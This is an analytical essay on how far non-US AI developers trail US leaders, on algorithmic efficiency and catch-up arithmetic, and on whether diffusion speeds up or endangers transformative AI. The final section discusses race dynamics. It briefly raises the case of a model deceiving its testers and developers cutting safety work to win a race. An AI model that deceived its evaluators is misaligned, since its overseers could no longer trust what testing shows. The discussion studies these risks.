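| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | ECI, within one point counts as equal | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI, nearest record-holders | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
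| Cloutier and colleagues | open models and early agent models | own set of benchmarks | to August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | own suite | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | cyber tests | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | open and closed models | public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
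| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | open and closed models | private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The evidence suggests that the best model from outside the United States trails the best released American model by five to nine months in general ability, with about seven months a reasonable central estimate. The lower end is based on Kimi K3's position that summer, and the upper end on private tests, with a small deduction for faulty hosting and leaked questions. Four months is too low as a general figure because it depends on treating models that are probably behind as tied. The lag between finished models, whether or not they have been released, is likely to be longer, perhaps by one to three months, but that adjustment is mostly a guess.

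The size of the gap is more certain than whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in cyber abilities was narrowing, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had widened since early 2025. None of this evidence shows that followers have caught up, or that the leaders' released models are a year ahead.

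## Can a leader stay ahead while others copy it?

A leader can stay ahead as long as it has more compute than its followers and stronger models are still worth paying for. Copying only brings followers up to levels the leader has already reached. Cheaper training makes copying affordable, but it also lets the leader build a better model with the same money. Automated AI research might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, although the leaders' pace up to September 2026 doesn't clearly show this happening.

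### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as turning money into performance in two steps. Chips turn an investment of i dollars into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chip makers keep improving hardware efficiency (f_h) and researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency (f_a), so the same money buys more every year. One result is an access effect: the price of a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. The other is a performance effect: a developer with an unchanged budget gets a better model.

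Suppose a new ability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. A large company gets there first, and for a while nobody else has the ability. As training becomes cheaper, a smaller company passes the threshold too, and eventually so does an individual. By then the large company's models can do things that neither of the others can match. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" to mean the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a new ability. If the ability is dangerous, governments and companies have that long to prepare for it.

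The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, who also keep their best methods secret and in some cases design their own chips. This favours the leader, but followers benefit from being able to download open-weight models that others trained.

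### When a compute advantage stops helping

More compute gives a developer no advantage once better performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the compute can hardly improve on them. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The leader stops improving at the ceiling, but the price of reaching it keeps falling, so more followers get there until all developers perform equally well.

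Diminishing returns have a similar but slower effect. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a tenfold advantage in compute always cuts a model's loss by 11%, so the absolute gain shrinks as the loss falls. Many routine uses of language models, such as sorting emails, may already be close to a ceiling. But transformative AI requires abilities that no model has yet, so developers probably won't reach a general ceiling before they build it.

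A company can also keep most of its customers after losing its technical lead. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good rival inconvenient. Early profits can also pay for a scale of operation that later entrants can't match. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects.

In zero-sum contests, where one side gains only what the other loses, a small lead can be worth as much as a large one. A trading program that reacts slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit from a pricing error. A lawyer with a slightly better model might win the case. A follower whose model is nearly as good may gain very little in these fields, even if ordinary users couldn't tell the two models apart.

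### How long does it take to catch up?

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. This gap is realistic, as Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier.

It helps to count in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold. If that grows by a factor of g each year, the time in years is

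t = ln 10 / ln g

If the follower's compute budget stays constant, g is 3 and the follower needs 2.1 years. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, g is 15 and the follower needs 0.85 years, or about ten months. How the lead changes depends on what the leader does in the meantime.

| Whose compute grows fivefold a year | Time to reach the leader's present level | Leader's advantage in effective compute by then |
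|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 25 months | 10 times |
| Both developers' | 10 months | 10 times |
| Only the leader's | 25 months | about 290 times |
| Only the follower's | 10 months | about 2.5 times |

When both budgets grow, the follower can reproduce today's best model in less than half the time, but it gets closer to the leader only if its budget grows faster than the leader's.

The largest developers have increased their compute about fivefold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute for notable frontier models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that spending on compute is growing four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. Each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute every year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If both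 companies pay typical prices, Anthropic's compute would therefore be growing about 5.2 times a year and OpenAI's about 3.9 times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to increase its funding as fast as the leader does to keep that ratio.

The same arithmetic converts a lag in months into a ratio of effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a four-month lag is a factor of 15^(4/12), or about 2.5, and the more likely lag of seven months is a factor of 4.9. Both are well below the leaders' tenfold advantage in total spending. Either the followers use their compute better, perhaps with the help of distillation, or the leaders' spending advantage is smaller in the training of any one model.

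These results assume that ability depends only on effective compute and that both developers gain equally from every better method. They leave out the months a follower needs to work out a new method and run the training. They also assume smooth progress, whereas Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others gradually learn to match it. The follower's gap can be much smaller at the end of such a cycle than at the beginning.

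### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

The threefold rate in the example is the best-known estimate, but it is near the low end of the published range. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from later stages of training, including those that produce reasoning models.

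In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI software improved sixfold a year. They used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much ability rises with compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better software. The result depends heavily on those three generations, which include only 12 models.

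The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several score levels on Artificial Analysis's index, the researcher found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median estimate is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60.

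| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for a follower with a tenth of the compute and a constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | pre-training only | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | many benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | least compute for a given score | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | least compute for a given score | 60 times | 7 months |

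Only MIRI's figures are meant to describe catching up. They include whatever makes a second model cheaper than the first, such as distillation (training on the first model's outputs) or knowing that such a model is possible. A leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from, so its own efficiency could improve much more slowly. The lower estimates are closer to a general rate of technical progress, which is why Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models.

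One pair of Alibaba's models fits MIRI's account. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes out its reasoning and uses many more tokens per answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used to generate answers instead.

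The MIRI estimates also vary too much to inspire confidence, ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year depending on the score level. A commenter objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had made later ones look unusually efficient. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained for these tests. The researcher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

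Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the *Rosetta Stone* study, calls the evidence shoddy. Several lower estimates agree, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out, but they measure different things. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates three times a year, but it uses the falling price of running open models, not of training them.

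For a follower, the estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year is probably too low, and the 60-fold estimate is probably too high. If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about eight months with a sixfold yearly efficiency gain and about six months with a 16-fold gain. Both lags are within the measured range of five to nine months, while a threefold gain gives a lag of ten months. This is weak support for the middle estimates, because the ratio of compute differs between developers and is often unknown.

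### What would it take to train GPT-3 in 2026?

GPT-3's training took 3.14E+23 operations. If the requirement had fallen threefold every year from 2020 to 2026, it would now be

3.14E+23 / 3^6 = 4.3E+20 operations

One A100, the chip Meta used for OPT-175B, could do this in 34 days at the speed Meta achieved. The cost would fall even faster, because chips have also improved. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 at cloud prices, well below Cottier's $12 million. Dividing the $4.6 million by 3 × 1.3 for each of six years gives about $1,300.

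A real training run gives some support to the first two years of this calculation. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of its price, while the formula predicts a fifteenth. The two are fairly close, given that one is a company's claim and the other rests on rough averages. But the gap grows over longer periods. If the price had kept falling to a tenth every two years, a copy would cost $4,600 in 2026, three and a half times the formula's answer.

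OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, allows a longer comparison. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates that training efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. Over six years, those rates would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of 64 to 15,625. The comparison shows only that the same compute now produces a better model, not that a thousandth of the compute could reproduce GPT-3's full range of abilities.

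The higher rates give absurd results over such a long period. At a 16-fold reduction per year, matching GPT-3 would take 1.9E+16 operations, about two minutes' work for that single A100. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 31 million parameters on 100 million tokens. GPT-3 had thousands of times more of both. We can't project a rate back to 2020 or forward indefinitely when it was measured over two years, at levels of ability where followers had stronger models to learn from.

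*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, and DeepMind's better balance between model size and training data. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so only the second change could make it cheaper to reproduce, and that change helps less when a developer trains a smaller model.

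In these experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 1E+15 operations and 26 times less in a run of 3E+16. Extrapolating the lines across five orders of magnitude, to 1E+23 operations, gives a combined gain of over 20,000 times. The study did not test better data or later stages of training. If the pattern holds, a published method helps a rich developer more than a poor one, and assuming that everyone benefits equally overstates how much followers gain.

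### Could automated research make a short lead decisive?

So far the leader's advantage has come from compute, so a follower might catch up by obtaining enough chips. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that this could change if models become good at AI research. The leader could then use its models to develop better algorithms and chips, and use those to build models that are even better at research. A follower whose models are a few months behind would have to wait before it could do the same. By then, the argument goes, the leader might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

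The gap keeps growing only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In the invented example below, the leader's algorithmic efficiency doubles in the four months after it automates its research. The follower automates six months after the leader and then follows exactly the same path. The table counts only the gains from automated research.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | If every doubling takes four months | If each doubling takes 20% less time |
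|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 times | 2.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 12 | 2.2 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 18 | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 74 times |

The follower is six months behind in every case. If progress slows, those six months matter less and less, but if each advance speeds up the next, they become decisive within a year and a half. Taken literally, the last column reaches infinity after 20 months, so something would have to stop the process, and the lead would be decisive only if it stopped late enough.

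Researchers describe the same condition using a number, r, called the returns to software research. Doubling all the research effort ever put into software multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress can sustain its own acceleration when r is greater than 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, the same research effort has achieved more, and r should be several times higher.

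Limited compute is the main reason to doubt such an acceleration. Researchers have to test ideas in large training runs, because many that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Automated researchers would need to run the same tests, and adding more of them wouldn't add chips. If much of past progress also came from running a few good ideas at growing scale, earlier estimates overstated the contribution of research, and r is lower than they suggest. Ho leans against an explosion because of the compute limit, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year.

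There may also be a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

These limits make a runaway lead less likely, but they don't help followers keep up. If experiments are the bottleneck, a developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments. It can also run more copies of its best model. Epoch AI therefore thinks automated research could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. The leader might gain a good deal even if its progress never sustains its own acceleration.

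Followers can automate their research too, and they don't always have to build a suitable model first. They could rent the leader's model or download an open one that is good enough. The leader can prevent renting by keeping its best research model for its own staff, and it would be more tempted to do so if the model was producing valuable discoveries. An open model would be some months old, and a follower with few chips could run only a few copies. Automation is therefore most likely to help a follower keep up if it has nearly as much compute as the leader, as OpenAI might if Anthropic were ahead.

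Insights may also leak when employees change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something works is enough for followers to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Leaks would slow the growth of a lead built on a few simple ideas. They would slow it less if the lead came from thousands of small improvements, each fitted to the leader's own systems, which automated research could well produce.

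### How far has automation gone?

The leading developers say their own models already play a large role in their AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

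Each company measured itself by its own definition, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The share of work done by models also doesn't measure how much they speed up development. If models do a quarter of the work but people still do the slowest part, the next model may not arrive much sooner.

Outside evidence points to a real but limited effect. Epoch AI measured how often contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool with a public codebase, completed pieces of code that would normally take very high effort. The share of working days on which they did so rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But this is only one kind of output, and writing code is only part of AI research.

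The leaders' overall pace has not visibly changed. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index scores of the models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Extended to early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the line reaches about 165. Astra scored 166. This doesn't rule out an acceleration inside the companies, which could take months to show up in released models.

Cunningham and others concluded in a September 2026 paper that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. That fits the index scores and is compatible with the companies' own figures. For now, a follower that is seven months behind has roughly seven months of ordinary progress to make up. However, Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in only half a year, so this conclusion could soon be out of date.

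## Does the spread bring transformative AI sooner?

The spread probably brings transformative AI (TAI) sooner, but only by months, unless TAI depends on an idea that the leader lacks. The leader would have made most of the followers' discoveries on its own by the time it needed them. The spread may matter more through its effect on investment, because a lasting change in how fast developers add compute can move the date as much as a large technical discovery. Spending and revenue in 2025 and 2026 suggest that followers have not driven investors away, but nobody can observe how much developers would have invested if there had been no followers.

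### Why it might

Cottier argues that diffusion benefits even the leading developer. No single developer is likely to be first to every insight TAI requires, because AI research has many possible directions and extra money produces insights irregularly. When others publish, the leader gets some of those insights sooner. For example, DeepMind followed OpenAI into large language models, but OpenAI, like anyone else, could read about the more efficient training behind DeepMind's Chinchilla.

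Followers also bring in money and people. A company that trains its own models hires engineers, buys chips and gives chip makers a reason to expand. More developers can try more ideas at once. A developer short of chips may also look for ways to train models with fewer of them, which a richer one wouldn't bother to do.

However, not all developers are working on something that TAI needs. Pilz and colleagues note that smaller companies may have to specialise because they can't match the leader's general ability. Their examples from 2023 include models for finance and for role-playing, and making a better role-playing model does little to bring TAI closer.

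In 2022, Cottier's best guess was that diffusion would speed up progress overall if publication habits stayed as they were. He had not worked through the question in detail and left most of it to later research.

### Why it might not

The main counterargument, from the economics of innovation, is that a company that can't stop others from using its ideas collects only part of their value, so it has less reason to pay for research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described in 1942 how a temporary monopoly makes products more expensive now, but its profits pay for new ones. If followers copy a leading model within months, its developer has less time to earn back what the model cost.

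The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applies this literature to AI and gives several reasons why companies would still do research if they shared the results. They need researchers of their own to understand and use what others publish. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even without legal protection. An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a way to reach difficult ore it already owns. And researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open company can recruit more easily.

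The second counterargument, that followers waste effort by repeating the leader's work, is partly true, but secrecy causes much of the waste. Bostrom notes that open publication reduces duplication because researchers can see what others have already tried. A follower uses more compute to rediscover a hidden method than to reproduce a published one.

Repeated work could delay TAI if it took chips away from the leader. Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic was struggling to get enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But followers can also rent their chips out. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips, so a competitor's purchase of chips added to a leader's supply.

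Finally, a company that can use someone else's model may not build its own. This is plausible for small companies, but they would have contributed least to TAI anyway. Meta and Microsoft, two of the richest customers, spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but still developed their own alternatives, which they have more recently been pushing staff to use. Spending that much on a rival's model is itself a reason to build one.

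Bostrom distinguished two kinds of openness that could have opposite effects. A law or social norm that forced every developer to share would lower the profits they could all expect, and he could not determine whether this would speed up or slow down progress. A single developer that chose to share more would leave its rivals' incentives mostly intact. He thought this would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the developer shared theory or methods rather than a competing product. But he also cited a 2003 economic model by Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a donor who gives away innovations displaces private research worth more than those innovations.

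Overall, Bostrom judged that a little more openness would have no more than "a modest influence" on the speed of AI development. He expected the short-term effect to be small because so much AI research was already public. The leading developers publish far less now, so if one of them opened up, others would learn more than they would have in 2017.

### What is a shared insight worth?

Suppose a follower publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for any given ability to a third, as Chinchilla did for GPT-3's loss. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, it would take

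12 × ln 3 / ln 5 = 8.2 months

to get the same gain from more chips. The method is therefore worth about eight months of growth in compute. TAI would not arrive eight months sooner, though, because the leader's other methods are improving too. If they triple its efficiency every year, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the new method saves

12 × ln 3 / ln 15 = 4.9 months.

The leader saves even this much time only if it would otherwise have lacked the method when TAI came within reach. In the invented timeline below, the leader reaches TAI in month 60 if it has the method by then, and in month 64.9 if it never gets the method. A follower publishes the method in month 12. The rows differ in what would have happened without that publication.

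| What the leader would have done by itself | TAI without publication | TAI with publication | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the method in month 24 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Found it in month 62 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Never found it | 64.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Found it in month 84, where TAI is impossible without it | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| Found it in month 24, where better models speed up all other work by 10% | 60 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
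| Found it in month 24, where the last 36 months of research can't start without it | 60 | 48 | 12 |

In the first row, the leader has better models from month 12 to month 24 and may earn more from them. But by month 24 it is where it would have been anyway, so the date of TAI does not change.

The result is different if progress builds on itself. In the fifth row, the leader's better models help it do 13.2 months of other work in those 12 months, and it stays 1.2 months ahead of its old schedule until TAI. This assumes the models speed up everything, including the supply of chips, perhaps by bringing in more revenue. If they speed up only research, the gain is two to three weeks.

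If research later sped up explosively, the leader would go through the same speedup 1.2 months earlier, so the 1.2 months would not get longer.

The largest gains occur when the leader is stuck without an idea that TAI requires or that years of further research depend on. Whoever publishes that idea could bring TAI forward by a year or more. In the last row, the date depends on the order of the research, so the chips also have to be ready by month 48. The strength of Cottier's argument therefore depends on whether TAI requires ideas that the leading developers don't have. If today's methods and more compute are enough, followers can save the leader only a few months, but if new ideas are needed, it helps to have many developers looking for them.

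The discoveries described so far mostly resemble the first row. OpenAI's staff had run the original scaling experiments that DeepMind's work on Chinchilla corrected, so they were well placed to find the error themselves. OpenAI had also trained o1 before DeepSeek published its recipe for R1. But leading developers rarely disclose which ideas they have taken from other people's papers, so there may be important exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

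### Do followers attract more money than they drive away?

Investment can matter as much as a large insight because it changes how fast compute grows. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, and it would reach TAI in about month 65 instead of month 60. So competition would bring TAI forward by about five months if it raised compute growth from fourfold to fivefold, and lost profits would delay TAI by as long if they lowered it from fivefold to fourfold.

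The largest technology companies have sharply increased their spending while followers have stayed within months of the leaders. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than the $257.4 billion they spent in the same months of 2025 (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, 2026). Their combined forecast for 2026 rose from more than $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

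On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many investors briefly feared that if a Chinese company could train a strong model cheaply, developers would need fewer chips. The later spending suggests that they were wrong, at least for the following two years, and fits Pilz and colleagues' performance effect. The one-day fall in share prices is evidence only of what investors feared, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek changed anyone's plans.

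The spending may not keep growing at this rate. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies brought in $144.3 billion more from operations than they invested, but in the same period of 2026 the difference was only $1.3 billion. They lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after publishing their third-quarter 2026 results, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a November survey of fund managers, cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

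Such a cut would not prove that followers had eroded the leaders' profits. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, the most of the four, partly because growth in its search business slowed. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, not because it expected less demand.

### What the leaders earn

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are a more direct test, because followers' models compete with their main product. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the comparison is approximate. Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly figures, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives its annualised revenue and commitments. OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), PYMNTS's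 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Hindustan Times's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
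| Spending commitments, mostly for compute, to the end of the decade | $452 billion | about $750 billion |

Prices have fallen sharply, as the profit argument predicts. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. But its revenue grew 30-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, because customers used its models far more.

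Customers also seem willing to pay extra for the best model. Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests on to different models, sent 13% of its text to cheaper open models in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, although one platform may not be typical.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Followers are probably five to nine months behind, so Anthropic earns most of a model's revenue before they can match it. Some customers would switch to the newest Claude even if there were no followers, so the figure does not measure how much revenue Anthropic loses to copying. It does suggest that the spread shortens the time a model is profitable, but not yet so much that the model isn't worth building.

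OpenAI's research depends more on investors than on profits, since its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Followers could therefore slow it down by making investors doubt its future profits. OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was asking for. But the people who spoke to reporters blamed its flat sales since September largely on the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, and Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in the same period. Some of the pressure on OpenAI clearly comes from another leader, and rivalry between leaders would continue even if followers could copy neither of them.

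Investment has grown very quickly even with followers less than a year behind, which makes one strong version of the profit argument hard to believe. This doesn't show that followers caused the growth. Without them, prices might have stayed higher and given the leaders more to invest, or the leaders might have felt less need to invest.

### Have rivals brought any dates forward?

After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would bring some of its releases forward. But releasing a finished model sooner doesn't mean the company trains the next one sooner. Earlier releases help bring TAI closer only indirectly, for example by earning money for more chips or giving other developers something to learn from.

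Evidence about training is weaker. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the company's core plan is to automate AI research, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it would slow development of its strongest models only if the whole industry did. These are one reader's conclusions from a document in which companies are expected to list everything that might go wrong. They suggest that rivalry gives Anthropic a reason to hurry, but not that any training run started earlier as a result.

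A rough check suggests that competition has not made the underlying research much faster. The leaders have been releasing models more than twice as often as in the previous era, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, but their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. If research had become much faster, the scores should have started to rise more steeply. The more frequent releases have therefore mostly brought smaller improvements. Competition may still have helped, because the scores might have risen more slowly without the extra spending.

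### GPT-3 then, GPT-3 now, and current know-how

GPT-3's publication probably advanced the field. Cottier guesses that it sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. If that is right, six months is closer to an upper limit on how far the publication moved TAI than an estimate of the effect. OpenAI was ahead and already had the result, so publishing it could speed up OpenAI only through what others discovered or spent in response. If the paper made the whole industry's investment start growing six months sooner, TAI might come nearly six months sooner. But much of the later investment followed ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022 and could have built without publishing GPT-3. A gain of zero to three months seems more likely, though this is a judgement from thin evidence.

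Releasing the weights of a GPT-3-class model today would not noticeably change when TAI arrives, because developers can already download far better models for free, and researchers who want to study an old one have several to choose from.

Spreading current know-how could bring TAI sooner, depending on who receives it. If the leader's methods reach a follower with fewer chips, the date of TAI stays the same unless the leader gets something back. The effect could be larger if they reach a company with more chips. Google expected to invest $195–205 billion in 2026 and Meta $135–145 billion, yet both had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. A company that matched the leader's methods and trained with three times the leader's compute would bring TAI forward by 4.9 months, the same as the threefold insight. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Google rents much of its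 compute to others, including Anthropic, and neither Google nor Meta spends all its money on training.

Know-how can also pass from followers to the leader, but this will seldom save the leader more than a few months unless it includes an idea the leader could not have found in time. Methods for automating AI research are the most likely exception, because they speed up other discoveries. If such a method became public a year before the leader would have found it, the leader could bring TAI forward by up to a year, provided that research rather than chip supply was limiting its progress.

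## Does a narrower lead make transformative AI more dangerous?

A narrower lead probably makes TAI more dangerous if the gap narrows between the developers closest to building it, because each then has less time for safety work that would delay its system. The effect can reverse when a follower is desperate enough to take large risks, since catching up may let it be more careful. Misuse of released models is a separate danger that depends mainly on who obtains a model and what they could have used instead.

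How long a developer can pause for safety work depends on its lead over its nearest rival. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were within weeks of each other, while the best followers were five to nine months behind. A follower that cuts its lag from nine months to five doesn't change how long OpenAI can pause before Anthropic overtakes it. The spread of methods between the leaders therefore matters much more for safety work than the spread of older models to everyone else.

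### Why a lead might buy safety

Some safety work slows a developer down. The developer may have to stop training to find out why a model deceives its testers, or hold back a finished model until staff can control it. Suppose this takes three months. A developer with a seven-month lead can do the work and still finish four months before anyone else, but one with a two-month lead would finish a month behind a rival that skipped it. The second developer might then skip the work too, reasoning that its own hurried system would be safer than the rival's.

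*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this argument to companies. A company that spends less on responsible development improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut spending too. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it. Fear may also lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners if they think the winner could turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

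The argument doesn't cover all safety work. Some of it can be done alongside training, and some makes a model easier to sell, since customers don't want a coding agent that ignores instructions. And while a lead gives a developer time to be careful, the developer could instead use those months to earn more money or build a bigger model.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

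A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. If its capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, it chooses the safety level

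s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If team Alpha has a capability of 0.9, team Beta has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, Alpha chooses a safety level of 0.6 (its lead of 0.3 divided by 0.5), which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To win, Beta would have to set its own safety level just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets Alpha win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to undercut Alpha. If Alpha were any more careful, Beta would gain by taking the risk.

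If Beta copies some of Alpha's methods and reaches 0.8, Alpha's lead falls to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. Reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower that chance to 60%. The numbers are invented, and the model measures a lead by how much skimping on safety would cancel it out, not in months, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk for different numbers of teams. The table uses µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

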